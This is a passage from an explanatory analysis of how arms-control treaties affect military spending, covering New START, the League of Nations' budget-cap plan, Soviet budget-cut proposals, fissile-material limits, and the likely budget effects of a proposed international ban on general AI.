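| 1,700 to 2,200 (Moscow Treaty, 2002) | Keeps its existing plans | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 (START II) | Puts more warheads on planned missiles | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | Buys more missiles, submarines and bombers | 114 to 172 | 3 to 8 |
| 6,000 (START I) | Fills its missiles and buys some more | 88 to 149 | 4 to 10 |
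| 6,000 | Buys as many as START I allowed | 410 to 439 | 24 to 28 |

The first row costs nothing because existing and planned forces already fell within the Moscow Treaty's limits under that treaty's counting rules, which counted bombers differently from New START. In the second row, the United States loads warheads from storage onto its missiles, which carry fewer than they can hold. This could roughly double the number of warheads deployed, at a one-time cost of about $100 million to the Defense Department.

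The much higher figures come from keeping the number of warheads on each missile low. A government might want this because a force spread over many missiles is harder to destroy and more flexible. But adding warheads then means building and operating more missiles, submarines and bombers. At 6,000 warheads, production would cost nearly three times the $240 billion the Defense Department already planned to spend on producing new nuclear delivery systems.

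The totals exclude the Energy Department's cost of making more warheads, as well as new bases and extra factory capacity, so the larger expansions would probably cost considerably more. They also exclude other reactions to the end of the treaty. New START gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, regular declarations and notice of changes in the other's forces. Without that information, the office suggested, the United States might spend more on intelligence, missile defence or shorter-range weapons. If so, inspections could have saved money by reducing the need for other ways of watching Russia.

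The office did not say how likely any of these forces was. With invented odds of 90 per cent that the United States would keep its plans or just add warheads, 8 per cent that it would buy enough new missiles, submarines and bombers for START II levels, and 2 per cent that it would do so for START I levels, the expected one-time cost would be about $20 billion, or $0.8 billion a year spread over 25 years. That is around a tenth of 1 per cent of American defence spending.

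The finding of "no added cost" may understate the limits' effect, because the office measured every scenario against current Pentagon plans, which officials had drawn up expecting New START or something like it to continue. If there had never been a treaty, they might have planned for more submarines and missiles. On the other hand, the United States had been content with fewer than 2,200 deployed warheads since the Moscow Treaty, which suggests that it did not want many more.

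### After New START

New START allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept, and when the treaty expired he called for a new one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

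American nuclear spending was already rising before New START ended. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, a quarter more than its 2023 projection. One reason was Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for that programme from about $78 billion to $141 billion. The increases paid for replacing an ageing force that complied with New START, which, like SALT, limited the number of weapons but not spending on them.

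One small sum can be linked directly to the end of New START's limits. To comply with the treaty, the United States had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million, less than 0.01 per cent of a year's defence budget, to make such tubes usable again. It barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026, the month after the treaty expired.

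It is too early to see a larger effect in either country's accounts. The first American budget year after the treaty ended began on 1 October 2026. Russia passed its 2026 budget before the treaty expired, keeps most of its nuclear spending secret and is fighting a costly war in Ukraine. In the budget office's scenarios, the United States could load stored warheads fairly quickly, but new submarines and missiles beyond those already planned would probably not be available before the late 2030s or early 2040s. Both countries could therefore deploy many more warheads long before the change appeared in their budgets, and they would face large bills only if they built more missiles, submarines and bombers to carry them.

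## Can a treaty limit the military budget itself?

All the treaties described so far limited weapons, so a government that saved money on one kind could spend it on another. A cap on total military spending would prevent this. If a state would have spent 100 and the cap is 90, it saves 10 whichever weapons it buys, and the offset rate is 0. Governments have proposed limits on military budgets since the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, but the major powers have never signed a treaty that contains one.

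### The League of Nations' plan

The most thorough attempt took place at the disarmament conference that the League of Nations opened in Geneva in February 1932. The delegates were already worried about reallocation, and in July 1932 they resolved to find a system that would lighten the cost of defence and keep limits on weapons from being "neutralised by increases or improvements in authorised armaments". A draft treaty would have capped each state's total yearly spending and, in separate articles, its spending on army and navy equipment.

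A committee of budget experts spent thirteen months working out whether caps on military budgets were practicable. According to the League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), they examined the accounts of nineteen states in full and ten in part. Those 29 states were responsible for about 90 per cent of the world's military spending.

The experts defined defence spending as the peacetime cost of creating, maintaining and training armed forces, and of measures directly connected with preparing to mobilise. They excluded spending that was mainly civilian, even if it would help the country in a war. The German expert, Worbs, objected that nobody could separate some large items from a country's general capacity for war, so each state would decide for itself whether to report them.

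Each state would enter its payments on a standard form, the Model Statement, and attach a table showing where each figure came from in its own accounts. The experts then had to decide how to treat spending that a state could keep off the form. Suppose a state spends 100 and must cut to 90. This table applies the committee's rules to invented amounts.

| What the state does | Reported spending | Value of what the forces receive | The committee's rule |
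|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels weapons worth 10 | 90 | 90 | A genuine cut |
| Moves military research worth 10 to a civil ministry | 90 | 100 | The state must report it, but may have to estimate the military share |
| Takes delivery of weapons worth 10 and pays next year | 90 | 100 | Unpaid deliveries count against this year's limit |
| Replaces soldiers paid 10 with unpaid conscripts | 90 | 100 | The limit ignores unpaid service |
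| Uses stored supplies worth 10 instead of buying more | 90 | 100 | The limit ignores supplies taken from stock |

The committee closed the loophole for late payment, but even under a cap on the whole budget, a state with conscription or large stocks could still have cut its reported spending without weakening its forces.

In May 1933 the delegations disagreed about whether the plan could start at once. The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) lists eighteen in favour, including France, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of published budgets first. Japan accepted limits in principle but also wanted to begin with publication. The United States preferred publication too, although a telegram released by the State Department shows that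 in 1932 its delegates had authority to discuss spending limits as a complement to limits on weapons. Britain's Labour government had planned to lead the campaign for budget limits, but it fell in 1931, and its successor reserved its opinion.

The doubters had good technical arguments. The United States had just left the gold standard, so nobody could predict what a currency would buy in a year's time. Some states were as much as nineteen years behind with their accounts. France, the leading supporter of an immediate cap, had not published audited accounts for several years, though it promised to do so in time for the treaty. Even with prompt accounts, the completed forms would arrive fourteen months after the end of the financial year. An earlier group of experts suggested averaging the limits over four years, because spending varies. The German and Italian experts warned that, with the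 averaging, the final check might come six or seven years late.

Politics probably mattered too. Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria had lost the First World War, and the peace treaties already restricted their forces. A cap based on existing budgets would have helped keep them behind France. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference ended without a treaty. The League's Assembly later recommended a convention that would require states only to publish their defence spending.

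### Matching cuts without a treaty

The Soviet Union revived the idea after the Second World War. *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), by Abraham Becker, a RAND economist who had served on a United Nations expert group on military budgets, counts more than twenty Soviet proposals in the two decades from 1948. The Soviet Union proposed a cut of at least a third in 1954, up to 15 per cent in 1956, and 10 to 15 per cent in 1958. Britain and France suggested a ceiling at the 1953 level in 1954, and the next year the French prime minister, Edgar Faure, proposed limits that would release money for poorer countries.

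The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to joint restraint at the end of 1963, when they coordinated small cuts in their military budgets. They signed no treaty, and Becker notes that both governments apparently intended the cuts for other reasons. If so, the arrangement saved little or nothing compared with what they would have spent without it. American strategic spending was already falling before the arrangement.

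At disarmament talks in Geneva in spring 1964, Soviet delegates urged other states to follow this "mutual example" and asked for a treaty cutting budgets by 10 to 15 per cent. They said its main advantage was simplicity, because each state would choose its own cuts, remaining "master in his own house", and would not have to reveal how its forces were organised. The American delegate replied that smaller budgets resulted from lower tension and could not cause it. He preferred a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers.

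The freedom the Soviet delegates praised was also a weakness, because a state could cut its budget by 10 per cent and still buy more nuclear missiles if it made deeper cuts elsewhere. A spending cap keeps the total from rising but does not stop a state from moving money within it.

Governments can easily arrange informal cuts because nobody has to define a military budget or inspect one, but they can also easily abandon them. American military spending rose with the Vietnam War from 1965. The Soviet Union raised the idea of budget cuts at the UN that December, then did not bring it up again for eight years, apart from a brief remark by Brezhnev in 1971.

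### The 10 per cent proposal

In September 1973 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent from the 1973 level during the next financial year. A tenth of the money saved would go to developing countries, and the states making the cuts would keep the rest. Other states with large economies or armed forces would be expected to follow.

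Developing countries generally welcomed the plan, but Western governments were sceptical and China was hostile. Mexico suggested an expert study to get past the disagreement. The UN General Assembly's *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members* (1973) records that on 7 December the Assembly adopted the Soviet resolution and, by 93 votes to 2 with 26 abstentions, a separate one requesting the study. The Assembly could not compel any state to cut its budget. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Reduction of military budgets* (1988), the other four permanent members opposed the proposal for various reasons.

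China objected that equal percentage cuts would preserve the superpowers' lead. If a superpower spends 100 a year and China spends 20, a 10 per cent cut leaves them spending 90 and 18, and the superpower still spends five times as much. It also keeps the weapons it bought in earlier years. To catch up, China would have to raise its spending while its rival's fell, which the agreement would forbid. Soviet delegates had argued in 1964 that equal cuts would not upset the balance between states of roughly equal strength. That argument was reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union, but not for China, Britain or France.

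Giving each state the same cash limit would avoid this problem but favor states where money buys more. Suppose two states each have 100,000 soldiers. One pays them $10,000 a year each and the other $1,000, so their wage bills are $1 billion and $100 million. A limit of $500 million on each would halve the first army and let the second grow fivefold. To set fair limits, negotiators would need to know what each state's money buys.

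### Prices and hidden spending

The League of Nations experts concluded in 1933 that military budgets could not be used to compare the armaments of different countries. Pay differed most, but equipment prices varied too, even within one country. Two small British warships built in the navy's own dockyard at Portsmouth cost about £226 a ton, and two built by the private firm Vickers cost about £200. This 13 per cent gap was larger than the cut Gromyko later proposed.

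Exchange rates make military budgets even harder to compare, because a currency can lose much of its value abroad while prices at home barely change. Converting every budget into dollars would then show a large cut in military spending when there was none.

Inflation changes what a budget limit allows, even within a single country. If prices rise by 20 per cent, a fixed limit of 100 allows a country to buy only what 83 bought before. The League's experts wanted to adjust limits for such changes but found no price index they could apply automatically, so they proposed that an international commission consider requests for adjustment case by case. They also admitted that budget limits would stop working if prices changed very quickly and at different rates in different countries.

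The Soviet budget combined all these difficulties. The Soviet government published only a single figure for defence, and Western governments suspected that it left out large sums recorded elsewhere. *Sitting on bayonets* (Becker, 1985) describes sharp disagreement among Western estimates of the level and growth of Soviet military spending. The CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden in 1976, so it could hardly have confirmed a cut of 10 per cent. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that defence cost 77.3 billion roubles a year, nearly four times the published figure of about 20 billion. A cut of 10 per cent in the published budget would have been less than 3 per cent of the total he announced.

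Becker judged disarmament agreements by three criteria: whether the sacrifices are fair, whether the agreement makes arms competition and crises less dangerous, and whether the parties can verify it. Verifying spending limits takes more information than verifying weapons limits, because the parties can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see payments to a weapons laboratory. At the UN in 1973, the British delegate Donald Maitland dismissed the Soviet plan as "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

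The Soviet Union did sometimes offer inspection. Its proposals of 1955 and 1956 would have given an international body access to records of military appropriations. From 1960 to 1962 it included similar terms in plans for general and complete disarmament, which would have abolished most armed forces, but it would not accept those terms for a budget cut alone. In 1964 its delegate refused to discuss how to verify a cut until states had agreed to make one. He argued that the League of Nations' long technical studies had produced no limits and that the Second World War had followed.

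He was right that the League's studies had led to no cuts, but without studies other governments could not know what they were being asked to match. Becker blamed Soviet secrecy for much of the deadlock. But a lack of information does not fully explain it, since China would have objected to equal cuts even if every budget had been public.

In *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure*, his 1977 testimony to Congress, Becker said that SALT I had clearly not reduced either superpower's spending on strategic forces. He saw distinct advantages in restraining military spending directly, but thought that defining and measuring it would be a serious problem.

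### Publishing budgets without limiting them

The study Mexico had requested led to expert reports in 1974 and 1976. The Soviet Union took part in the first report, which the experts adopted unanimously, but then opposed further technical work. In 1980 the General Assembly introduced a standard form for governments to report their military spending every year. The form breaks spending down by type (pay, operating costs, purchases, construction and research) and by branch of the armed forces. Reporting is voluntary, and the form sets no limit on spending.

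Published budgets can show how fast spending is growing even if they are incomplete. Suppose a state spends 100 and hides 30 per cent. If its real spending rises to 110 and it still hides 30 per cent, the published figure rises from 70 to 77, and other states see the correct growth rate of 10 per cent. But if the state keeps the published figure at 70 and hides the whole increase, they see no growth. Regular reporting therefore builds confidence only if other governments believe that the accounting method stays the same, or can ask about changes.

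The League's experts thought that comparing one country's figures from year to year would be more informative than comparing countries, but that it could still mislead. They gave the example of a state that finishes building a fortress. Its spending falls, although the fortress has made it stronger. A government that wanted to reassure its neighbours would have to explain such changes.

Becker hoped a reporting system would also gradually lead Moscow to disclose more. The Soviet Union began reporting its military spending to the UN only as the Cold War was ending, after Gorbachev had decided on greater openness for wider reasons, so the reporting form probably had little to do with the change.

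### Limiting an input instead

A treaty could also limit a physical material that every weapon of a certain kind needs. For nuclear weapons this is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. If each warhead needs 4 kilograms of plutonium, a state with 20 tonnes can build at most 5,000 warheads, however much money it has. Inflation does not change that number, and the state cannot use civil funds to make more plutonium without running a reactor and a plant to extract it.

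Inspectors can check a limit on the production of fissile material more directly than a limit on a budget, because a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country and is produced in a small number of specialised plants. In April 1964, a few months after their matching budget cuts, the United States and the Soviet Union announced reductions in their production of fissile material for weapons without signing a treaty. Since 1993 governments have discussed a treaty to end such production, but they have not concluded one.

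A production ban would not remove existing stocks. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and a state can reuse it from old warheads in new ones. Any material a state produced secretly before the ban would also be hard to find. An input limit would therefore restrict future growth much more reliably than it would reduce today's arsenals.

A ban on new fissile material would also save little money, because warheads cost far less than the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Even if the ban ended all spending on making warheads, the government could still buy new weapons to carry the warheads it already had.

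## What would happen to state spending on AI under a ban on general AI?

A ban on general AI, which is AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, would probably resemble a limit on fissile material more than a limit on battleships. Inspectors can't easily judge how capable a program is, but they can count the specialised chips needed to train the most capable ones. Governments could still spend money on narrow AI, which does one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising targets. No state has agreed to such a ban, so its effect on budgets can only be inferred from the proposals, current spending and earlier treaties.

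### What the proposals would forbid

Engineers train an AI system by running data through it and adjusting its internal settings. They measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a FLOP limit as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous, and reports that draft treaties generally set the limit lower than existing legislation does.

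*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result.

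In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, since better algorithms could otherwise get round the limit on computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of how states could prohibit superintelligence. The draft would also affect general AI short of superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues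 want progress to stop before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research.

The proposed bans would not take away the general AI that people already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could train a new model on that scale under the bans, but governments and companies could keep using existing ones.

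The agreement would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP and about two years to do 10^24, so a secret project using 16 chips would progress slowly.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) bases its proposed ban on what a system can do. The website of the same name opposes systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends "Tool AI" instead. To make the ban enforceable, it also proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate of that computation. Its chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, urges people to build many other forms of AI.

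Both proposals would let states build most narrow military AI. Scher and colleagues promise exceptions for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Under their thresholds, a government could train a small target-recognition model without approval. A larger one would need approval from the coalition, whose inspectors would check that the training used only approved methods. Armed forces would also have to let inspectors monitor how they used the chips in their larger computing centres, which many generals would resist more strongly than the ban itself.

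Aguirre's definition allows more AI spending. A drone that chooses its own route and target is autonomous but not general, so a state could spend any amount on such drones as long as their software stayed under the cap on computation.

### How much governments spend on AI

The Trump administration's latest defence request to Congress, from April 2026, totals $1.45 trillion. It includes $102.5 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy", according to the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The last column of the table is an inference from the proposals above.

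| Item | Request ($ billion) | Would a ban on general AI limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and other uncrewed systems | 16.9 | No |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | No |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 | No |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Probably not |
| People, exercises and upkeep for autonomous systems | 4.3 | No |
| Computing for AI, mostly government-owned | 46.0 | Partly |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Unclear, as the details are secret |
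| Projects to speed up the use of AI | 0.5 | Partly |

A ban would leave more than half of the request untouched. Computing makes up 45 per cent of it, and only part of that counts as spending on general AI because the same chips can run narrow AI.

Congress has provided far less than the administration wants. The Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops and tests uncrewed systems, had $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The computing programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

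Nearly all of the new money depends on a separate $350 billion bill that Congress has not passed. Republicans used the same procedure, reconciliation, in July 2025 to give the armed forces $152.3 billion, which they can commit until September 2029. The Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* divides that money among 260 subsections. But another reconciliation bill faces opposition within the party, and the committees that write the ordinary budget have covered only a small part of the request. The House committee's bill gives the autonomous systems group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion, about 5 per cent of what the administration asked for.

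Even the size of the Pentagon's request depends on what counts as AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives $58.5 billion for AI-related investments in the 2027 request. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, says this figure includes joint command-and-control systems and that $46 billion of it pays for several years of work. Adding the drone programme would bring the total to about $112 billion, if the two don't overlap. The previous year's request had $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

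China does not publish what it spends on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from public purchase notices, that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. Those notices would not include secret contracts, and the estimate predates today's general models, so current spending could be many times higher. The estimate is also not comparable with the American request, which includes whole drones and data centres.

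Private companies spend much more on AI than either government. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that private American laboratories were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and that China was copying their models for a fraction of the price (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

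State spending on AI can rise under a ban even as total AI spending falls, because the total includes private investment. Suppose a government spends 100 on AI and companies spend 900, including 600 on developing new general models. If a ban ends that 600 and the government raises its own spending to 115, total AI spending falls from 1,000 to 415 while state spending rises by 15 per cent. The ban would succeed for people who want to slow AI down, but not for people who hoped it would save taxpayers money.

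### If the money moves, and if governments save it

Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their agreement, but their list does not include government budgets. The scenarios here are inferences with invented numbers, not forecasts by those who propose a ban.

Suppose a state spends 100 a year on AI, 40 of it on general AI and 60 on narrow AI. A ban ends the spending on general AI. In the first scenario, the state moves the whole 40 to narrow AI. It also spends 10 to replace general models it used to buy from private companies, and 5 on verification. In the second scenario, it saves half of the 40, needs no replacements and again spends 5 on verification.

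| | Before the ban | All the money moves | Half is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow AI already planned | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Extra narrow AI | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Replacing private models | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Verification | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 115 | 85 |

The gross saving is 40 in both scenarios. If we count only money that stays within AI, the offset rate is 1.25 in the first scenario (50 out of 40) and 0.5 in the second. State AI spending rises if the extra narrow AI and the replacements together cost more than 35.

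Lower AI spending would not guarantee lower military spending. In the second scenario, the government might spend the other 20 on destroyers. State AI spending would still fall to 85, but total military spending would rise by 5 because of the inspections.

The first scenario relies on a mechanism that has operated before, as when navies that could no longer order battleships built cruisers, but the earlier record does not support an effect of the size the scenario assumes. The offset rates estimated for Britain in the 1920s, 0.3 to 0.8, would give a total of 77 to 97 here. Among the agreements with usable estimates, the ones that cost more than they directly saved, such as the signed CFE treaty, required no expensive cuts. A ban on general AI would also cost more than it saved for a state that had not planned to build any. Its AI spending would rise from 100 to 105, with the whole increase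 going to verification.

The best historical support for the second scenario comes from around 1990, when military budgets fell mainly because tension eased. That evidence would not apply to a ban signed by two states that remained hostile.

The simple model of weapon substitution can be used to estimate how much the rivalry would have to calm for a ban to cut spending. If general AI counters 40 units of threat at a cost of 1 each, and narrow AI does the same work at 1.5 each, then the first scenario's bill of 50, including replacements, implies that the threat has shrunk by only a sixth. For the bill to fall to 20, the threat would have to shrink by two-thirds. State AI spending stays at 100 if the threat shrinks by about 42 per cent.

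How much the threat shrinks depends on why governments buy general AI. A government that buys it because a rival does can stop when the rival stops, but one that buys it to schedule maintenance would still need that work done. The American request reflects both motives. Officials justify the smaller AI projects partly as a way to stay ahead of adversaries, but those projects would also automate intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance, which the armed forces would want done whatever China did.

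### Where the money could go

The Pentagon already has other purchases it could fund with any money freed by a ban. In June 2026, Michael said that if the reconciliation bill failed, officials would consider giving up some of their "exquisite weapons and systems" to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Officials who would consider that trade would probably also spend money freed from general AI on autonomous weapons, but Congress would decide whether they could keep it.

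Little state spending on AI could go into training under the ban. With a chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of chip time. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, that costs less than $1 million, so a hundred such runs would use about 0.2 per cent of the money requested for AI computing. Governments would also have to pay staff and collect data, but a state that wanted to spend billions on legal AI would still mostly buy drones, sensors and computers to run the software. "Collaborative autonomy" makes up only 8 per cent of the request for the drone programme.

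What counts as reallocation also depends on how AI spending is defined. If a government moves 20 units of spending from training general models to buying drones, an accountant who counts only software and chips as AI will record a saving of 20 on AI, while one who counts the whole drone will record none.

The cost of replacing private models depends on the kind of ban. Private developers spread the cost of a general model over many customers, so the government might pay $100 million a year to use a model that cost $5 billion to develop. If a ban forbids the use of such models and the government instead orders separate narrow systems for 20 tasks at $50 million each, it pays $1 billion, plus the cost of keeping the 20 systems up to date.

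Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the government could keep using existing models, so it would need few replacements at first. Spending on replacements would grow as those models became outdated, so the second scenario might describe the first few years of a ban better than its second decade.

A ban might also prevent the armed forces from saving money by using general AI to employ fewer people. The Senate committee's bill provides $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, so a force 5 per cent smaller would save about $10 billion a year. But the Congressional Research Service found no official statement of intent to use AI to shrink the forces. It expects that some units may use the time they save for training or operations, and that new work such as monitoring algorithms may offset reductions elsewhere. If so, a ban would reduce the forces' performance more than their savings.

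### What would tell the two scenarios apart

The US budget request for drones was growing fast before any ban on general AI was in prospect, so a later rise in spending on narrow AI would not by itself show that money had moved there from general AI. A rise concentrated in the offices that had lost general AI programmes would be better evidence.

An analyst could also look at the rival state's spending. If the second scenario held because a ban had lowered tension, both states should also cut spending that the ban does not cover, such as defences against each other's drones. If they cut only general AI and kept buying drones as before, the saving would have another cause, perhaps a finance ministry taking the money back.

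What the government would have spent without a ban will be as hard to establish as it was for the battleships of 1921. Suppose a ban stopped the whole $46 billion computing programme, half of the money moved elsewhere and verification cost $5 billion over the same period. Measured against the budget request, the government would save $18 billion. If Congress would have funded only $10 billion of the programme, and half of that moved elsewhere, the government would save nothing.

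Some of the money may also disappear without a ban. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, has described about $50 billion for autonomous weapons as a one-time investment. If Congress approved it in the year before a ban, spending would drop sharply the next year with or without the ban. House appropriators doubt that such purchases are one-time. They argue that the annual budget should pay for recurring procurement, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If they are right, spending without a ban would be higher after the first year than Hegseth's description implies, and an analyst could credit a larger drop to the ban.

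### Building general AI in order to trade it away

A state might build up general AI before a ban so that it has something to give up in negotiations. The longer the talks last, the more it spends on this buildup. This is a particular problem with AI because a large data centre can be built in a year or two, far less time than the superpowers took to negotiate START. By the time two governments agreed on a ban, each might have paid for its entire programme.

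A government that funds a general AI programme as leverage in negotiations could still use some of what it bought after a ban. For example, it might spend 50 on the programme, including 35 on computer chips and buildings that it can later use for narrow AI. If it would have bought these for narrow AI anyway, the programme adds only 15 to its total spending. Otherwise the full 50 is extra, and the state ends up with more military computing than it had wanted.

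The draft's treatment of existing models gives governments a second reason to hurry. A government that could keep any model it trained before the agreement took effect would want to finish as many as possible. If a state spent an extra 20 a year for two years in this rush, and the ban then saved it 15 a year as in the second scenario, it would take almost three years to recover the money.

A rush would also make the ban more expensive. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. If these controls raised the yearly cost of verification from 5 to 15, the total in the second scenario would be 95 instead of 85. Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency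 and confidence-building measures. That is politically easier than signing everything at once, but it gives governments longer to accumulate things to trade.

However, the United States may not need to spend public money on a bargaining chip, as it did when it funded Safeguard from the defence budget. An American president could offer to stop the laboratories of private AI companies, at little direct cost to the budget. China's leaders could make a similar offer, though a smaller one if the United States is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up.

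A new government programme is weak evidence that a state is building something to bargain away. The Pentagon's computing programme went from nothing to a request for $46 billion in a single year, but officials justify it by saying that scattered groups of chips waste money and that the armed forces need more computing. They have not presented it as something to give up.

### Differences between AI and ships

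Governments paid for the ships and missiles that earlier treaties limited, so they kept any savings. Private firms pay for most general AI, so most of the gross savings from a ban would go to their investors, who might put the money into other industries. Governments would pay for verification but get only a small share of the savings.

A ban could also move work from private budgets to public ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a strong research field with a record of success over many years. Companies now pay for some of this research because they want to sell general AI. If a ban removed that motive, governments might have to pay instead. Another suggested condition is a development project under global monitoring. If states funded that project, lifting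 the ban could raise state AI spending even more than imposing it did.

General and narrow AI also share more of their equipment and staff than battleships and cruisers did. A data centre that trains general models can use the same chips to run narrow ones the next day. The substitution model suggests that money and equipment would therefore move more easily, but that replacing what the ban removed would cost less. If narrow AI did the work at 1.1 times the cost of general AI instead of 1.5, spending on that work would fall once the threat shrank by more than 9 per cent. The first scenario's total of 115 is therefore hard to reach for tasks that narrow AI does almost as well. It is more plausible for tasks that need a general system, such as planning a campaign, where the nearest legal substitute might be a large staff of officers.

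Cheaper inputs would complicate the comparison further. The Congressional Research Service notes that the armed forces compete with private companies for people with AI skills. A ban would leave many of those people looking for other work and leave the companies with chips they could no longer use for training. Suppose this cuts the price of narrow AI by a fifth. A state that buys as much narrow AI as before spends 48 instead of 60. If it responds by buying a quarter more, it still spends 60, so the buildup would not show up in its budget.

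AI development is harder to see than a ship or a missile silo, but Scher and colleagues argue that chips are visible enough to monitor, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive ones from a concentrated supply chain. Under their proposal, inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records, power use and intelligence, and at first would need continuous physical access to them. They could have many chips to track, since half of the Pentagon's $46 billion would buy the equivalent of about 736,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or 46,000 times the number that anyone could keep outside a monitored building.

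The cost of verification also depends on whether the ban on research holds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, a task that takes 16 chips today would take about five next year, two the year after, and one the year after that. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips for the same assurance, so the 5 for verification in the example would be enough only for the first year.

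Supporters of the draft could answer that its ban on research exists to prevent this, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would monitor them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. But a researcher's new idea is even harder to detect than a chip, so governments might prefer to pay these people to do other work. Paying 20,000 of them $300,000 each to work on narrow AI would cost $6 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the total is well above the highest American estimates for the cost of inspections under START.

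Doubt about a rival's compliance would also limit how much a ban reduces the perceived threat. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival is secretly continuing with general AI. If a full halt by the rival would remove 40 units of threat, the government can expect a reduction of only 30. It then has a reason to spend money guarding against the remaining 10, for example on intelligence or on a team that could quickly restart its own programme. Scher and colleagues admit that existing chips make a quick restart possible, and say that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen a restart to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using safe AI. That makes the ban easier to accept, but leaves each side paying to watch for a sudden restart.
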